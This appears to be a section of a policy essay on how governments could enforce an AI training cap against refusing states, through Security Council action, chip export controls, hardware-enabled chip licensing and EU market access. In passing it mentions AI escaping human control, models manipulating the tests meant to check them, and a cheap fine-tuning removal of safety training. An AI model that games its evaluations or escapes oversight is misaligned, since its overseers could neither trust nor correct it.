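If most governments want a cap on AI training, a state that refuses might be a permanent member of the Security Council, a state that a permanent member protects, or an isolated state with a large data centre.

| | Permanent member | Protected state | Isolated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest earlier case | Russia over Ukraine | Syria under Assad, North Korea since 2022 | Libya in 2011, Iran from 2006 to 2010 |
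| Who could authorise the cap? | Nobody, without its consent | The Council, if the protector abstained | The Council |
| Who could carry it out? | Its own government | Chip exporters, or the protector | Chip exporters, the data centre's operator, or foreign armed forces |
| How long would it last? | Until the state changed its mind | Until the protector could veto a renewal | As long as exporters cooperated |
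| Who would accept it? | Most governments, if the state had agreed | The protector's opponents, and some others | Most governments at first |

A permanent member of the Security Council is the simplest case, because it would veto the measure. The General Assembly could still recommend that states withhold chips or other goods from it. Against China this would add little, because the United States already restricts the chips China can buy. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory withhold chip-making machines, memory and finished chips from the United States, but this is very unlikely because two of the three rely on American military support.

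The US government might agree to a cap, but it has been reluctant to bind even American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes a White House accord from autumn 2026 that includes sensible safeguards, such as independent evaluators, but leaves companies free to ignore them.

How much protection a state gets depends on which country protects it. Russia could veto a Security Council order against a friendly government, but it could not supply the advanced chips that other countries withheld, because it struggles to buy them itself. China could supply some. If the protector were the United States, an American company would probably be running the state's data centre, and only the US government could order the company to stop.

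Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Russia, France and Britain would lose the power to block action against their allies unless they joined the Executive Council. If they stayed out, only American and Chinese allies would be protected. Russia would have little reason to accept this.

Syria also shows how a protected state might give way. In 2013 Russia helped arrange the removal of Assad's chemical weapons because American air strikes looked likely. A protector might similarly arrange inspections of an ally's data centres to prevent something worse. Like the Syrian deal, this one would depend on the government's own declarations.

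The isolated state is the only one the Council could lawfully compel with much confidence. Its data centre should not be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, though detecting sites with fewer than 1,000 is much less certain. Satellites can show the building and its power supply, but not whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Inspectors would have to enter the building to find out, and the state would control their access.

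An embargo would work slowly. The state would have to import new AI chips every few years, but it could finish a training run within months. The company operating the data centre could act much faster. American and Chinese companies run most of the world's rentable AI computing power, and their governments could order them to shut down their systems and bring their engineers home. The state might then seize the building, but it would struggle to keep the machines running without foreign parts and software.

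Bombing would be faster still, but it could hurt people in other countries. Stauffacher describes how strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. A copy of the trained model might also survive elsewhere, which is the most likely reason bombing would fail against an isolated state.

The isolated state is also the least likely of the three to exist, because a government without powerful allies has trouble buying tens of thousands of advanced chips.

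### Where the comparison is weak

Governments that intervene to stop atrocities, as under R2P, are protecting other countries' citizens, which is one reason so few offered soldiers for Rwanda. A dangerous AI system could harm people anywhere, so governments enforcing safety measures would be protecting their own citizens and would have more reason to act.

Chesterman explains that existing international law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states, and to notify those at risk. A government that trained a dangerous model and refused all checks might breach that duty. Other states could then demand that it stop, and perhaps impose trade restrictions, but the breach would not entitle them to use military force.

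Cross-border danger therefore makes action more likely but no more lawful. It also gives every government the same excuse to act. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how rivals might attack the United States first if they came to believe, even wrongly, that American AI would let it dominate them permanently. American promises not to exploit such a lead would be hard to trust, because the temptation would grow with the lead and the next government might have other intentions. If a training run justifies self-defence, as it would under Article XII of the draft, China could use the same argument to justify attacking a data centre in Texas.

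The second difference is that the major powers may fear the same thing. Russia lost nothing when Assad's forces killed Syrians, whereas nobody in Washington or Beijing would be safe from an AI system that had escaped control. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting.

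Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments don't need shared values to agree on when to slow down. They could choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models manipulating the tests meant to check them, and both slow particular kinds of work when those signs appear. Wagman admits that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident that the other is also constrained.

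That is a sound basis for a bargain between two willing powers, and perhaps for joint pressure on smaller states, but a much weaker one for compelling an unwilling state, because each government fears the other's lead as well as losing control of AI. A government that suspected cheating would probably speed up its own training.

A third difference is that the refusing party might be a company. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) argues that AI is moving power from governments to firms, and notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index counted in 2022. A government might therefore accept a cap but be unable or unwilling to impose it at home. This makes AI less like the atrocities R2P covers, which are usually committed by the state, and more like the private trade in bomb parts that Resolution 1540 was meant to stop.

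The comparison holds on other points, and imposing measures is often harder in the AI case. The UN could send convoys into Syria because Assad's troops did not control the border crossings it used, but a government normally controls the territory where its data centres are.

Evidence of danger would also be easier to dispute than evidence of a massacre. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models reliable and complete, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. They cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that although a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe. This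 would settle who has to produce the evidence, but a refusing state would have no reason to accept the rule.

An independent agency would help, but only up to a point. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Backovsky and Bryson rightly present this as proof of the agency's independence, but the United States still invaded Iraq within weeks.

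### Chip export controls

Governments already have some ways to pressure an unwilling state without a Security Council vote. The most direct is to refuse to sell it chips, which requires only the agreement of the few countries that dominate the supply chain. This can affect an isolated state, most protected states and, to some extent, China.

Export controls have had mixed results so far. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that it said rivalled the leading American systems, although the controls had restricted its access to chips. Smugglers also get round the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025.

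At 2025 prices, that sum would have bought about 5,000 H100s. A cluster of that size might escape foreign intelligence services, and it could pass the draft treaty's upper limit in two or three days if the chips worked together efficiently. Export controls can keep a country from matching the largest American data centres, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a threshold as low as 10^24.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody supervises, which leaves regulators with less information. This is a problem, though probably a smaller one for the largest training runs, which are harder to hide.

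Export controls are also selective by design. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that nine governments agreed in November to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. None of them is likely to use the same controls against the United States. If they later used the controls to enforce a safety cap, China would say the cap continued an existing policy under a new name, and many other governments would find that plausible.

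### Controls built into chips

Future chips could enforce some limits themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could confirm roughly where the chip was, or prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the run. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

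The second processor could also block the chip from running without a current licence or a regular update, perhaps every three months. An expiry date would then have the opposite effect from the one it had in Syria, where a deadlock in the Council closed a crossing. A deadlock over a licence would stop the training run, so the state that wanted to train would have to win the others' approval.

The design has unsolved technical problems, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government. Millions of chips without such controls are already in use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) therefore propose combining limits inside chips with export controls, production caps and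 a worldwide chip register. They warn that the system would probably collapse if any main part were missing.

The political question is who would hold the keys. Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If Washington alone held them, it could shut down computers in another country's hospitals or banks over an unrelated dispute, so buyers would turn to Chinese chips, even slower ones. If the United States and China had to approve licences together, each could veto the other's training runs. They might accept that for a few very large runs, but they are unlikely to accept it for the computers their armed forces and economies rely on. Smaller states would have less choice, because they would have to buy whatever chips the two powers were willing to sell.

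### Access to a market

The European Union can put pressure on companies without asking their governments. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can test models, require providers to reduce the risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

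Access to the EU market is the only one of the three levers that clearly affects American developers. It works because they want European customers, even though Washington dislikes foreign regulation. The EU also has a better claim to legitimacy than a coalition that bombs a data centre, because it sets conditions for sales on its own territory.

A company can escape the EU AI Act by giving up sales in the EU. The Act also does not cover military AI or research on a model before its release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use without breaking the rules on models for sale. The Commission can stop Europeans from buying a model, but it cannot stop its training in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. Its power is therefore weakest over secret state projects, which may be the most worrying.

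The threshold also misses smaller changes. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than twenty cents. European enforcement is also selective, since American and Chinese companies make most of the models above the threshold. The rule is the same for everyone, but a California company that pays a large fine may feel singled out.

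The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, is a more encouraging example of this kind of pressure. Its standards are not a treaty, and it cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. Russia was on the first list, in June 2000. It passed a money-laundering law the following year, came off the list in 2002 and joined the organisation in 2003.

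Governments could publish a similar list of countries that allow unsupervised training above a compute threshold, and cloud companies, insurers and chip sellers might treat those countries with the same caution. The pressure would work best on a state that wanted foreign business and gave up little by following the rules, as Russia did in 2001. Iran and North Korea have kept their nuclear programmes despite years on the task force's list. The task force also decides by consensus. In 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, its members suspended Russia but did not put it back on the list.
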